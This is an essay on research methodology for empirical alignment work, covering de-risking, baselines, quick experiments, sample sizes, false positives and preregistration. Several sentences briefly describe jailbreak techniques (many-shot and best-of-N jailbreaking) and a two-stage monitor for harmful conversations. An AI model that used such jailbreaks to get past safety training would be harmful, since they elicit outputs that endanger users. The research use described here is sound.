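Steinhardt calls this quick check de-risking, which means finding out whether a task is feasible without completing it. He thinks it can improve efficiency much more than sorting alone, and suggests de-risking every part as far as possible before carrying out the project in full. In his example, the researcher has to set up a large dataset and then train a model on it, and either step could fail. He recommends downloading a few thousand examples, reading some of them and computing a few summary statistics before doing the rest of the work. If four datasets in a row are unsuitable, the researcher learns this without training a model on any of them.

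In terms of the sorting rule, de-risking splits a long task into a short risky piece and a long safe one. Building the dataset in the alignment example came last because it was 16 hours of work with only a 10% chance of failure. If an hour of reading samples would reveal any problem with the dataset, that check scores 0.1 and should come second, ahead of the fix. If the tasks can be done in any order, this reduces the expected time from 11.8 hours to 11.3. The saving is small because the dataset was likely to work. De-risking is most useful when a part is likely to fail and a lot of work depends on it.

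Experiments on language models are particularly easy to de-risk because a researcher can prompt the model directly. Perez says that a single message to a model, sent from a phone, is sometimes enough, and that looking for the quickest check can yield ten or more times as much information in the same time. Miranda gives an example from outside machine learning. A team with about 16 million comments from CNN's website wanted to know whether ordinary people become trolls when provoked. Miranda thinks the right first step was to read thirty comments that moderators had flagged, which takes about half an hour and bears more directly on the question than training a classifier to predict who would troll. Miranda also recommends doing everything outside the main test in the laziest way that works, such as reusing code or labelling ten examples by hand.

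It is harder to decide when to write tools, such as scripts that automate a task. A tool speeds up all later work, which is a reason to write it early. But researchers often learn what they need from a tool only by first doing the work without it. Steinhardt points out this trade-off but doesn't resolve it.

### Ceilings, baselines and brute force

A part may also work, but not well enough to be useful. Steinhardt recommends measuring a ceiling on how well the whole system could perform. The researcher replaces a hard-to-build part with a version that cheats, for example by looking up the correct answers in the test set, and sees how well the rest performs.

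Suppose a team wants to catch harmful conversations with a two-stage monitor. A low-compute probe on the model's activations flags suspicious conversations, and a language model then classifies those as harmful or harmless. Before spending three weeks building the probe, the team can use the true labels to pass every harmful conversation to the second stage, as a perfect probe would. If the language model recognises only 60% of them, the system can't catch more than 60% with any probe, and the team should work on the second stage or choose another design.

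A baseline is a simple or ready-made method that gives a quick lower limit on what the team can achieve. Here, it might be a keyword filter that catches 55%. If the ceiling were 60%, three weeks of work on the probe could gain at most five percentage points. If the ceiling were 95%, there would be 40 points to gain, and a first version that caught 75% would be halfway from the baseline to the ceiling. Without the baseline and the ceiling, the team couldn't tell whether 75% was a good result. Steinhardt warns that complicated methods often do worse than simple baselines, which is another reason to run the baseline first.

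When a team is unsure about only one part of a project, Steinhardt advises cheating on everything else. For example, a team might be confident in the language model but doubt that activations contain enough information to flag harmful conversations. Replacing the probe with a perfect stand-in would leave that doubt untested, so the team would build a rough probe and use true labels for the second stage.

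A slow, brute-force method can also stand in for the final one. If one method is easy to write but takes a lot of computing time, and another is fast but difficult to write, Steinhardt suggests starting with the easy one, as long as it isn't so slow that it holds up the rest of the work. For example, an interpretability researcher who wants to know which parts of a small model matter for some behaviour can switch them off one at a time before writing a method that estimates all the effects at once. The researcher can later check the fast method's results against the slow ones. Perez similarly advises trying best-of-N sampling before reinforcement learning, because sampling many answers uses extra computation but needs no training and little code.

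### How far the assumptions hold

Sorting by failure per hour assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. In research, they often succeed or fail together. Suppose a project needs a behaviour to appear in both English and French (2 hours and a 50% chance of success each), and also needs an automatic way to detect it (5 hours, 60%). The rule puts both language checks first. But if the behaviour always appears in both languages or in neither, the French check is sure to succeed once the English one has, so it can wait until last. That order takes 5.1 hours on average, compared with 5.5 for the sorted one. In this example, revising the probabilities after each result and sorting the remaining parts again would be enough to find the better order. But Ünlüyurt's review reports that finding the best order is computationally hard when the dependence between parts can take any form.

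Steinhardt describes a more serious kind of dependence, where an experiment shows no promising results until several parts of the setup are right at once. If there are three steps with ten possible versions each, a researcher has at most 30 versions to try when each step can be tested separately, but 1,000 combinations when the steps can only be tested together. Ceilings can help, because a part that is allowed to cheat is known to work, so any remaining failure must come from another part. Steinhardt mainly recommends looking for reasons why a whole approach can't work, since a single failed attempt usually rules out very little.

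Another problem is how to estimate the probabilities. Steinhardt says the numbers in his examples are made up, and that in practice he only sorts tasks into rough groups by their chance of success. He is better at estimating how long tasks take, and with practice his estimates are off by about 30% on average, though occasionally by much more. He thinks others can improve within a few weeks by breaking work into tasks of 20 minutes to 2 hours, writing down an estimate for each, and recording how long it took.

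Rough guesses are often good enough. In the alignment example, the researcher should check for the behaviour first unless they are more than 92% sure it will appear, and should leave the dataset until last unless its chance of success is below 36%. Small errors can change the order only when two scores are close, and then the wrong order adds little time, such as the six minutes in Steinhardt's example.

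But people can only sort the risks they have thought of. In the working note *Michael Bernstein*, independent researcher Andy Matuschak wanted to try Bernstein's method but doubted that people can really identify the biggest risk. Matuschak often hadn't known what it was, and had fallen into self-deception when trying to work it out. Better estimates for the listed parts won't reveal a problem missing from the list. A crude version of the whole project, with cheating or brute-force versions of most parts, is more likely to expose one.

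The model also assumes a fixed goal, so that it is clear what counts as failure. Steinhardt admits that researchers are often trying instead to solve the most interesting problem they can in some area, but he doesn't think this changes the principles much. It does change the calculation, because he measures the "information" from a necessary part by how likely that part is to end the project. A part with a 99% chance of failure therefore comes before an equally long one with a 50% chance, even though the researcher is already almost certain how it will turn out. This order makes sense for avoiding wasted time on the other parts, but someone who is still looking for a question has no such list of parts and usually learns more from an experiment whose result they can't predict.

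Nanda has that second situation in mind when he advises ranking experiments by information gained per unit of time. Perez is often in it too when he works bottom-up. He doesn't consider it a big loss if a direction turns out to be unimportant, since he may have spent only a couple of hours or a few messages on it. Estimating the probabilities for such a short test could easily take longer than running it.

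## How quick and how small can an experiment be?

The guides that discuss single experiments all recommend making them quick, because a confused researcher needs many rounds of feedback and can't plan one round before seeing the result of the last. Extra computers let the researcher try more variants in each round, but they rarely remove the need for another round.

Perez thinks a junior collaborator is doing really well if an hour-long weekly meeting is too short to discuss all their results. Part of this is skill at designing minimal experiments, so that they rarely have to wait for a run to finish. Speed only helps if the question is worthwhile, so Miranda teaches students to pick a direction before working on "velocity", Bernstein's term for how fast they reduce risk once they have picked one.

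### From chat messages to reinforcement learning

Perez tries versions of an idea in a fixed order and skips a step only for a very strong reason. The quickest methods come first, in line with the rule for alternatives, and each step can also produce something the next one can use. The prompt that worked best in a chat window becomes the prompt for best-of-N sampling, and the best samples can become training data for fine-tuning.

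He starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt whenever the replies reveal a misunderstanding. This is enough to find out whether a behaviour is common. If a model shows it on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of never seeing it in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% if p is above 26% for 10 tries, or above 3% for 100. So someone who sees nothing in 100 messages can drop a project that needed the behaviour to be common, but not one about rare failures. They have also learned little about prompts unlike the ones they sent.

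Next he adds one to ten ideal examples to the prompt, and then, if he can find labelled data, as many examples as will fit. If the replies improve sharply, the model could already do the task and just hadn't understood what he wanted, so he may not need to train it. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post recommends much the same order, and also uses such prompts to get a sense of what training would do. If 50 examples work much better than five, for instance, fine-tuning on thousands looks more promising than if the extra 45 made no difference.

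The next step is best-of-N sampling, which, according to Perez, often scores about as well as reinforcement learning and needs little tuning. It exposes a bad scoring rule and shows whether the model produces good answers often enough for reinforcement learning, which can only reward answers the model gives. If only one answer in 10,000 is good, there is a 99% chance that 100 samples include none, and nearly all the answers graded during reinforcement learning would be failures.

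Fine-tuning is the first step that changes the model, and the first whose failure is hard to interpret, because the examples may contain no pattern the model can learn or the learning rate may have been ten times too high. Perez first checks the loss on unseen examples, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answers. It should be lower than the loss from random guessing, which is about 0.69 (−ln 0.5) for a choice between two answers. The commenter would try at least four learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and at least 1,000 training examples before giving up. The runs are independent, so they can all go on the same night.

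Before running reinforcement learning, researchers should know that the model sometimes succeeds and that the scorer can detect success. The training run then tests whether the model can learn to succeed reliably.

This order suits a researcher who wants to get a model to do something. But prompting can't show whether rewarding a model for cheating on tests makes it dishonest elsewhere, because that question is about the effects of training. Even that question may not require reinforcement learning, and the commenter suggests a simpler experiment: fine-tuning the model on high-scoring answers and studying how its behaviour changes.

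### Runs that fit into a night

Once a project needs long runs, Perez limits the frequent ones to about 16 hours. A run that starts at 6 p.m. finishes by 10 a.m., and the researcher spends the day reading the results and setting up the next run. He thinks anything longer is almost never worth it.

The 16-hour limit leaves a full eight-hour day for preparation. If preparation takes only two hours, a 22-hour run still allows one round a day. A five-hour run also allows only one, because it finishes too late in the afternoon for the researcher to prepare another. A four-hour run allows two, one during the day and one at night. Before working to shorten a run, it is therefore worth checking whether the time saved would make room for another round. Cutting a run from 14 hours to seven, for example, may reduce the bill without adding a round.

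Most of Perez's suggestions for shortening a run involve using fewer examples, processing less text for each one, or doing less computation on that text. These savings multiply. A test on 10,000 questions that takes 60 hours would take six with 1,000 questions, and about three if the model also wrote answers half as long. He also suggests shortening prompts and checking that the model stops writing where it should, since otherwise it may keep producing unneeded text. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can make each step faster. For fine-tuning, he mentions LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The software may also be slow. The commenter under Hughes and Perez's post says that a common function for generating text can take 30 times as long as a specialised library. The software is worth checking first, because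 changing it leaves the experiment the same.

Switching to a smaller model is riskier, because it may behave differently. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest Perez worked on to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that when eleven of the winning tasks were tried on even larger models, performance started to improve again on six of them. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. Nanda uses the smallest possible model to test code before running it on the model of interest. That is safe, since most bugs will show up on either model, but a conclusion about behaviour needs an early check on the larger one.

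An overnight run that crashes at 7 p.m. wastes a whole round. The commenter puts the steps likely to crash as early in a script as possible, and also guesses the run's speed and cost beforehand and checks those guesses against the first few minutes. Hughes and Perez save the model's responses as they arrive so that they can restart a run without losing progress. For overnight jobs, they tend to prefer AI companies' batch services, which are cheaper and process more requests. A batch can take hours to come back, though, so it is a poor choice for an experiment that would otherwise finish the same morning.

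### Minutes instead of nights

Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are quick enough. One plot every five minutes is nearly 100 in a working day, compared with Perez's one overnight run. But at the start of a project, Perez also gets a result every few minutes, by sending chat messages.

Nanda calls notebooks a lifesaver for this kind of work. A notebook is a document divided into blocks of code, called cells, that can be run one at a time while the program keeps its data in memory. *you and your research agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why this saves time. The researcher loads a large model once, then reruns only the cell they have changed. With an ordinary script, a trivial mistake just after loading means starting again from the beginning. If loading takes three minutes and the researcher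 changes the code 40 times a day, a notebook saves two hours a day.

Nanda also recommends keeping results in a simple table in the notebook, so they are easy to plot in new ways. He suggests training on a small amount of data first to check for any sign of an effect. The commenter also starts small when fine-tuning. A run with a one-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor often gives some signal within minutes, and having to interpret that signal leads the commenter to think of boring explanations for a surprising result.

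Before any experiment that will take more than 30 minutes, Nanda stops to brainstorm alternatives and asks whether the planned experiment is the fastest way to get the information. Five minutes of this is worth it if it leads to a version that is 15 minutes shorter one time in three, and five minutes is negligible compared with an overnight run.

### What 300 examples can show

Perez suggests cutting a test set to 1,000 examples, which he calls "pretty safe", or even to 300. He got the lower figure from plotting trends for the Inverse Scaling Prize and wouldn't recommend going below it. The examples should be a random sample, since some datasets aren't shuffled and the first 300 may all be of one kind.

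Suppose a model misbehaves on about half of the test prompts. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.9 percentage points for n = 300. For a difference between two conditions, each tested on its own 300 prompts, the standard error is √2 times larger, or 4.1 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 8 points. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the margin falls to 4.4 points.

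Using the same prompts in both conditions reduces the margin of error without adding examples. Some prompts are more likely than others to cause trouble in either condition, and comparing the results prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. At rates near 50%, this gives margins of 5.7 points for 300 examples and 3.1 for 1,000, the same reduction as doubling the number of examples would give.

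For instance, suppose a model misbehaves on 150 of 300 prompts before fine-tuning and on 129 of 300 afterwards, a drop of 7 points. If the two runs used different prompts, the drop is within the 8-point margin. If they used the same prompts, the researcher can count how many results changed. Suppose the behaviour disappeared on 55 prompts and appeared on 34; the margin is then about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

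A researcher has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than the margin. If the true difference and the margin were both 8 points, the measured difference would fall below the margin about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors.

| Examples per condition | 95% margin, separate prompts | 95% margin, same prompts | Difference detected 80% of the time, separate prompts | Difference detected 80% of the time, same prompts |
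|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| 300 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

(Percentage points, for rates near 50%, with Wang's rule for the same prompts.)

With 300 examples per condition, a researcher can easily tell whether fine-tuning has cut a behaviour from 50% to 30%, but can't reliably distinguish 50% from 45%. If the conditions use separate prompts, the researcher would detect that smaller difference only 23% of the time, and would need about 1,570 examples per condition to detect it 80% of the time. The same relative change is harder to detect when a behaviour is rare. Telling a rate of 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 separate examples per condition, even though halving a rare failure may matter a great deal.

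Detecting a trend takes fewer examples, which helps explain Perez's figure. Suppose the rate rises steadily from 40% to 60% across five model sizes, with 300 separate examples for each. The 5-point difference between neighbouring sizes is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the researcher couldn't be confident that any single step was real. But a line fitted through all five points has a slope about 5.5 standard errors above zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

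When there are no more questions to add, a researcher can ask each one several times. In Wang's paired comparisons, more of the noise typically came from models giving different answers to the same question than from the choice of questions, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the first kind. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions. For two models scoring near 50% on it, the scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be significant if analysed separately, 8 if paired, and 2 to 4 if paired and averaged. If questions are easy to write, though, it is better to ask 1,200 different questions once than 300 questions four times, because new questions reduce both kinds of noise.

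Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. The correct number for that example is about 730, because pairing should halve the variance there and Miller reduces it by only a third. But the example also assumes that the model's answers add no randomness to the scores. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and rates near 50%, Wang's rule gives about 2,200. Perez's 1,000 is therefore enough for differences of 5 points or more on the same prompts, but too few for a difference of 3.

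All these figures assume that the examples are independent, and in alignment research they often aren't. A researcher might ask a language model for ten variants of each of 30 scenarios. If results on variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for 300 unrelated prompts. The 300 prompts then give only as much information as about 55 unrelated ones, and the 8-point margin grows to 19 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The remedy is to treat each group as the unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

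Extra test examples can't make up for having only one training run. Wang found a test on which models that differed only in their random training seed showed statistically significant differences more often than chance would explain. Suppose the seed alone typically shifts a rate by 4 points. Testing one trained model on 1,000 examples then gives a standard error of 4.3 points for the training method as a whole, while testing three models on 300 different examples each gives 2.8 points. The second design uses fewer test examples but needs two more training runs, so it makes most sense when training is cheap.

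### Rough code and careful code

Researchers can also save time by writing rough code, at the risk of introducing bugs. Hughes and Perez divide projects into two modes. In de-risk mode, the researcher tries to answer an important question as fast as possible, usually in a notebook, and skips documentation and thorough code review. For example, Perez's team tested the idea for many-shot jailbreaking in about 50 lines of notebook code. This technique gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of the model complying with harmful requests. In extended mode, a team moves its code into scripts and modules, writes tests and reviews changes.

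Hughes and Perez recommend switching to extended mode once an idea looks feasible and is about to need a lot of compute or more people. Some projects start there because they need complicated infrastructure from the outset. The engineering guide from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction between "individual sprint mode" and "standard mode". Hughes and Perez chose different names because much of their research stays in de-risk mode for a long time. Perez does about 75% of his work in it. This is compatible with his earlier guide, which puts the vast majority of a project in an "execution phase", because the phase describes what he is trying to find out, while the mode describes how carefully he writes the code, and he can carry out much of a project in notebooks.

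One reason to start with rough code is that most early code is soon discarded. Suppose careful code takes 16 hours longer to write, and one idea in four passes its first test. Writing careful code for all four ideas takes an extra 64 hours, while writing it only for the one that passes takes an extra 16. If the careful code then saves an hour a day, it takes 16 working days to make up the time, so a two-week project is better off with rough code.

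The same reasoning applies to code review. Two hours of review with a 10% chance of catching a bug saves eight hours on average if the bug would make the team repeat 80 hours of work. If the bug would make them repeat only four hours, the review saves 24 minutes on average. Hughes and Perez therefore ask all the main contributors to look at changes to the core code, but often approve their own notebooks and experiment scripts. They still keep each experiment's files in a dated folder, even if this means copying code, so that they can run it again months later.

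Notebooks are quick because everything stays in memory, but this also makes them prone to bugs, since a plot can depend on a cell that the researcher has since changed, deleted or run in the wrong order. Restarting the notebook and running it from the top will reveal many of these problems, and Hughes and Perez say that moving the code into scripts often catches bugs too. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes getting some of the benefits of careful code earlier. Its author built a tool that makes every experiment repeatable and easy to resume, but checks exploratory results only for major mistakes until later work depends on them.

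Perez leans heavily towards speed and improves the code when he notices that poor quality is slowing the project down. This works for messy code, but a bug that quietly changes the results may not slow anyone down. Chat models, for example, are trained with particular markers around each message, and a model given the wrong ones may answer somewhat worse without crashing. A five-minute experiment with such a bug can waste weeks if it leads the researcher to give up on a good idea or pursue a false one.

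Nanda accepts that people can move too fast and lose more time to bugs than they save. Nanda suggests trying different speeds to see what works, keeping time for reflection, and looking for ways to save time without taking less care, such as choosing a better experiment or writing a function for a tedious task. Logging working time helps, because inefficiencies are often easy to fix once someone notices them. Nanda also thinks it does little harm to believe something false for a while during exploration, as long as the researcher moves quickly and keeps trying to disprove it.

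Different experiments will tend to contradict a wrong hypothesis, but if they share code with a bug in it, a hundred quick plots can contain the same error. For the wrong-markers problem, Nanda recommends comparing the model's score on a standard test with the official score, which makes sense to do before making the first hundred plots.

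## When does exploring end and testing begin?

Quick, rough experiments are good for finding ideas but provide only weak evidence that any one idea is true. At some point a researcher has to stop looking for a hypothesis and start trying to refute one. Nanda and Perez both divide a project into parts, but only Nanda's division marks this point.

### Stages and phases

Nanda's first stage is ideation, or choosing a problem. In the second, exploration, the researcher doesn't yet know which questions to ask and aims to gain information. The third, understanding, begins when the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false. The researcher then tries to find out, to their own satisfaction, whether the hypothesis is true. In the last stage, distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims and gathers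 enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

For example, a project might start by asking what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat, which can't be tested as it stands. After some exploring, the researcher might arrive at the hypothesis mentioned earlier, about a summary stored at the end of the user's turn, which an experiment can contradict. Nanda finds that most of the work often goes into discovering that *where* the model stores information is an interesting question, after which a precise hypothesis follows easily. The stages also overlap. Nanda considers it normal for a strange result, or an experiment that turns out not to make sense, to send the researcher back to exploring for a while.

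According to Nanda, some junior researchers get stuck without a hypothesis because they think they are testing when they are still exploring. Nanda suggests things they can do without one, such as reading the model's outputs, varying the prompt, looking through the dataset, or spending five minutes listing whatever seems odd. This diagnosis comes from Nanda's experience as a supervisor, and a student with a badly chosen problem would look much the same. But these activities take only an afternoon, so they are worth trying whatever the cause.

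Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* describes an exploratory phase, an execution phase and a writing phase. In the exploratory phase, Perez talks to colleagues, skims papers and builds prototypes that take a day or less. In the execution phase, he tries to keep an experiment running almost around the clock. The writing phase covers both internal notes and the paper. Unlike Nanda's stages, which are based on what the researcher knows, these phases are based on the work the researcher is doing.

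| Nanda's stage | What the researcher has at the start | Aim | Perez's phase at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | An area of interest or a mentor's suggestion | Choose a problem | Exploratory |
| Exploration | A problem, but no definite hypothesis | Gain information | Exploratory, often continuing into execution |
| Understanding | A hypothesis that evidence could refute | Find out whether it is true | Execution |
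| Distillation | A conclusion the researcher believes | Give other people strong evidence for it | Writing |

Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, while Perez puts the vast majority of a project in the execution phase. Both can be right because they define the phases differently. Someone who runs fine-tuning jobs every night for six weeks without a definite hypothesis is executing by Perez's definition and exploring by Nanda's.

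Perez doesn't name a separate phase for trying to refute a finding. In his account, researchers tend to notice missing experiments while writing, once they have the main results. That is less of a problem for the projects his workflow is designed for, which try to get a model to do something. If a new attack makes a model comply with 80 harmful requests out of 100, that result is most of the evidence needed to show that the attack works. A claim about *why* it works needs more testing, and the writing phase is a bad time to start, because by then the researcher has spent months on the claim and may have a deadline.

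### Why the standard of evidence changes

During exploration, following a false lead may waste an hour, while overlooking a true one may ruin the whole project, so the researcher should follow up anything promising. False positives do more harm once other work is going to depend on the answer. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off. Exploratory researchers try not to miss anything that might work, while confirmatory researchers try to weed out what doesn't. The paper adds that confirmatory researchers have to state the hypothesis in advance and test it on different data from the data that suggested it.

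Suppose a researcher reading transcripts notices a model giving in to a user who says something false about nutrition and mentions being a doctor. That one conversation is enough reason to look further and, if the transcript is genuine, it shows that the model *can* behave this way. But it doesn't show that the model generally defers to doctors. To test that, the researcher has to count how often the model gives in to doctors and to everyone else in a random sample of conversations. The sample needs to be random because people remember the striking conversations.

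Even a clear difference in the counts might have a boring explanation. Perhaps doctors in the transcripts mostly talk about medicine, and the model gives in more easily on medical topics. The researcher can check by sending the same false claims with and without the sentence "I'm a doctor". If a third version with "I'm a plumber" has the same effect, the model is responding to any mention of a job and not to medical authority. Nanda values experiments like this, where each explanation predicts a different result, and recommends taking five minutes before a test to list the ways the hypothesis could be false. Nanda also warns against ending exploration at the first plausible hypothesis, since the right explanation is usually one nobody has thought of yet.

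A new method also has to beat a strong baseline before researchers can claim that it works. Nanda's example is a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is of practical interest only if it works better than putting the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which LSTMs, an older type of neural network, outperformed newer models once properly tuned.

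Baselines can also test explanations. Researchers who developed a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the activations. According to Nanda, later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the addition only had to be large enough to disrupt the model.

### How searching produces false positives

The guides contain little about statistics, though fast exploration makes false positives very likely. When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Someone who makes a new plot every five minutes looks at the data 20 times in under two hours.

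Whether to believe a positive result also depends on what share of the ideas people test are true. Suppose one in ten is true, and each test detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are true, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 900 false ones, 5%, or 45, also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct (the match with the previous figure is a coincidence).

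Now suppose the researcher tries ten independent variants of each experiment and reports the best. Nearly all of the 100 true ideas will produce at least one positive result, but so will about 361 (40%) of the false ones. Only 100 of the 461 reported findings, or 22%, are then true. In practice, variants often share data, so their errors are correlated and the share of true findings would usually fall between 22% and 64%.

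Researchers can present exploration as testing without intending to mislead. They reword a prompt, drop some odd examples or switch to a more suitable measure, and each change seems sensible. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts do. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and forget the second.

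Perez recommends plotting data with both axes on a logarithmic scale to look for power laws, where one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In his work on best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries many variations of a harmful request until one succeeds, the team found a power law only after they plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate rather than the rate itself. This is good exploration, but anyone who tries enough transformations will eventually find one that makes the points look straight. A fairer test would be to fit the line to results from up to, say, 100 attempts and check whether it predicts the success rate at 1,000.

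One remedy is a stricter threshold. Someone who knows they ran 20 tests can divide 5% by 20 and require p < 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive just below 5%. (The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) Few people keep count while exploring, though. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda suggests doubting any exploratory result unless p < 0.001, because the number of possible hypotheses is so large. At that threshold, 20 independent tests produce a false positive 2% of the time. Keeping 80% power takes about 2.2 times as much data as a 0.05 threshold would, which is often feasible. In *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, Paul Bogdan, a psychologist who worked on interpretability with Nanda, similarly advises anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect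 more data.

Nanda and Bogdan both support this with the same replication figures from psychology. Of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The one-in-ten example gives a similar pattern. If the replications also had 80% power, 74% of the stronger results and 37% of the weaker ones would replicate. This is some reason to take the arithmetic seriously, although nobody knows whether one in ten is the right proportion for alignment research, and psychologists usually can't collect more data as easily as alignment researchers can.

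A low p-value only makes luck an unlikely explanation for a result. Herrmann and colleagues warn against routinely adding significance tests to machine learning papers, because the theory behind the tests assumes random samples from a defined population, and a few popular datasets aren't a random sample. A test also can't correct a comparison that already favours one method. They cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could rank almost anywhere depending on which datasets and measures were chosen. They still want researchers to use significance tests, but to think more carefully about the experiment's design first.

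### Fresh data and written predictions

Repeating the winning experiment on new data is usually a better remedy than a stricter threshold, and it doesn't require the researcher to remember how many variants they tried. If the researcher retests each of the 461 positive findings from the ten-variant search once, about 80 of the 100 true ones will pass, along with about 18 of the 361 false ones. Of the findings that pass, 82% are true, compared with 22% before the retest.

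Testing on new data also corrects exaggerated effects. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt all have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tries each on its own random set of 300 questions. On average, the best version will score about 55% by luck. On another 300 questions, it will probably drop to around 50%.

With language models, getting new data may only require writing more prompts. When examples are scarce, the researcher can set some aside before exploring and use them once, at the end. If they look at the score, adjust the method and measure again, the held-out examples have become part of the exploration. Even people who know the rule can be tempted to do this. Hofman and colleagues asked six machine learning PhD students, who regularly built predictive models, what they would do if a model scored lower than expected on held-out data. Three described steps that would have reused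 those data, although they had just followed a procedure designed to prevent this. The study is tiny and the question was hypothetical.

Held-out data also have to be separate from the training data. Bogdan recorded a small model's activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) while it answered 50 questions, which gave over 10,000 examples. A simple classifier trained on some of these tokens could identify which answer the others came from with over 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. So if a researcher trains a probe to detect whether an answer is correct and splits the tokens at random, the probe can do well just by recognising which answer each token came from. The researcher should keep all the tokens from an answer on the same side of the split.

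Testing a method fairly is harder for the people who invented it. Lange and colleagues argue that the first evaluation of a new method, in the paper that introduces it, should nearly always count as provisional. The inventors know their method best and want it to win, and they may have developed it on the same datasets they use to test it. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 papers from two biostatistics journals and found that 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same paper. Only one stated its hypotheses explicitly, though authors often described their results as "expected". Herrmann and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that survey, believe that most machine learning experiments are likewise exploratory work presented as confirmatory. They list many published gains that later studies failed to reproduce, but concede that nobody knows how common the problem is.

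Writing the prediction down beforehand deals with a different problem, which is that people adjust the question to fit the answer. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, and it can happen without the researcher noticing. Nanda recommends keeping track of which results came before a claim and which came after, and preregistering claims informally. In the doctor example, a few lines would be enough:

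- We expect the model to accept false claims at least 10 percentage points more often when the user says "I'm a doctor".
- We will use 500 new claims, each with and without that sentence, and the grading prompt we have already fixed.
- We will exclude only replies that were cut off.
- A difference below 5 points will count against the hypothesis.

The researcher can still analyse the results in other ways afterwards, as long as they label those analyses as exploratory.

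But a successful prediction doesn't prove the explanation behind it. In one project, Nanda concluded that a small network was probably using a particular algorithm before the team had its main evidence, which then seemed to support this. Later work found that the network was using a different algorithm, based on the same area of mathematics. The results fitted both algorithms, so neither predicting them in advance nor collecting fresh data would have revealed the mistake. The team needed an experiment in which the two algorithms would produce different results.

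### Should researchers preregister formally?

In formal preregistration, researchers deposit a time-stamped plan with an independent registry before they collect or examine the data, so readers can see which analyses were planned. It is common in medicine and psychology. Hofman and colleagues designed a version for predictive models that researchers fill in twice. Before training anything, they state the question, the measure of success, the baselines and how they will choose the test data. After training, but before the final test, they describe the finished model, report any changes to the plan and say whether they have already looked at the test data. They are free to experiment between the two stages. In a trial with six students, several needed reminders to commit to a choice, but all but one saw clear value in the procedure.

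Machine learning has also tried a stronger form, in which reviewers accept a paper before any results exist. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS hosted a pilot workshop in 2020, with papers published in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* explains that authors submitted a plan, and reviewers judged the argument and the design because there were no scores to compare. The NeurIPS proposal for a second workshop called the pilot successful but noted that the field still had little experience with the practice. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, saw no sign that the workshops had changed how people worked.

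Søgaard and colleagues were responding to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), by van Miltenburg and colleagues, which recommends preregistration for research on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Their response argues both sides through two invented philosophers, Socart and Zeny. Socart, the sceptic, points out that good work often has no hypothesis to register. For example, one well-known paper explored how a multilingual model transfers what it has learned between languages, and its authors could hardly have predicted which features of the languages would matter. Zeny replies that exploratory work wouldn't need to register. Socart still worries that registered papers would seem more trustworthy, so supervisors would steer students towards safe, predictable projects.

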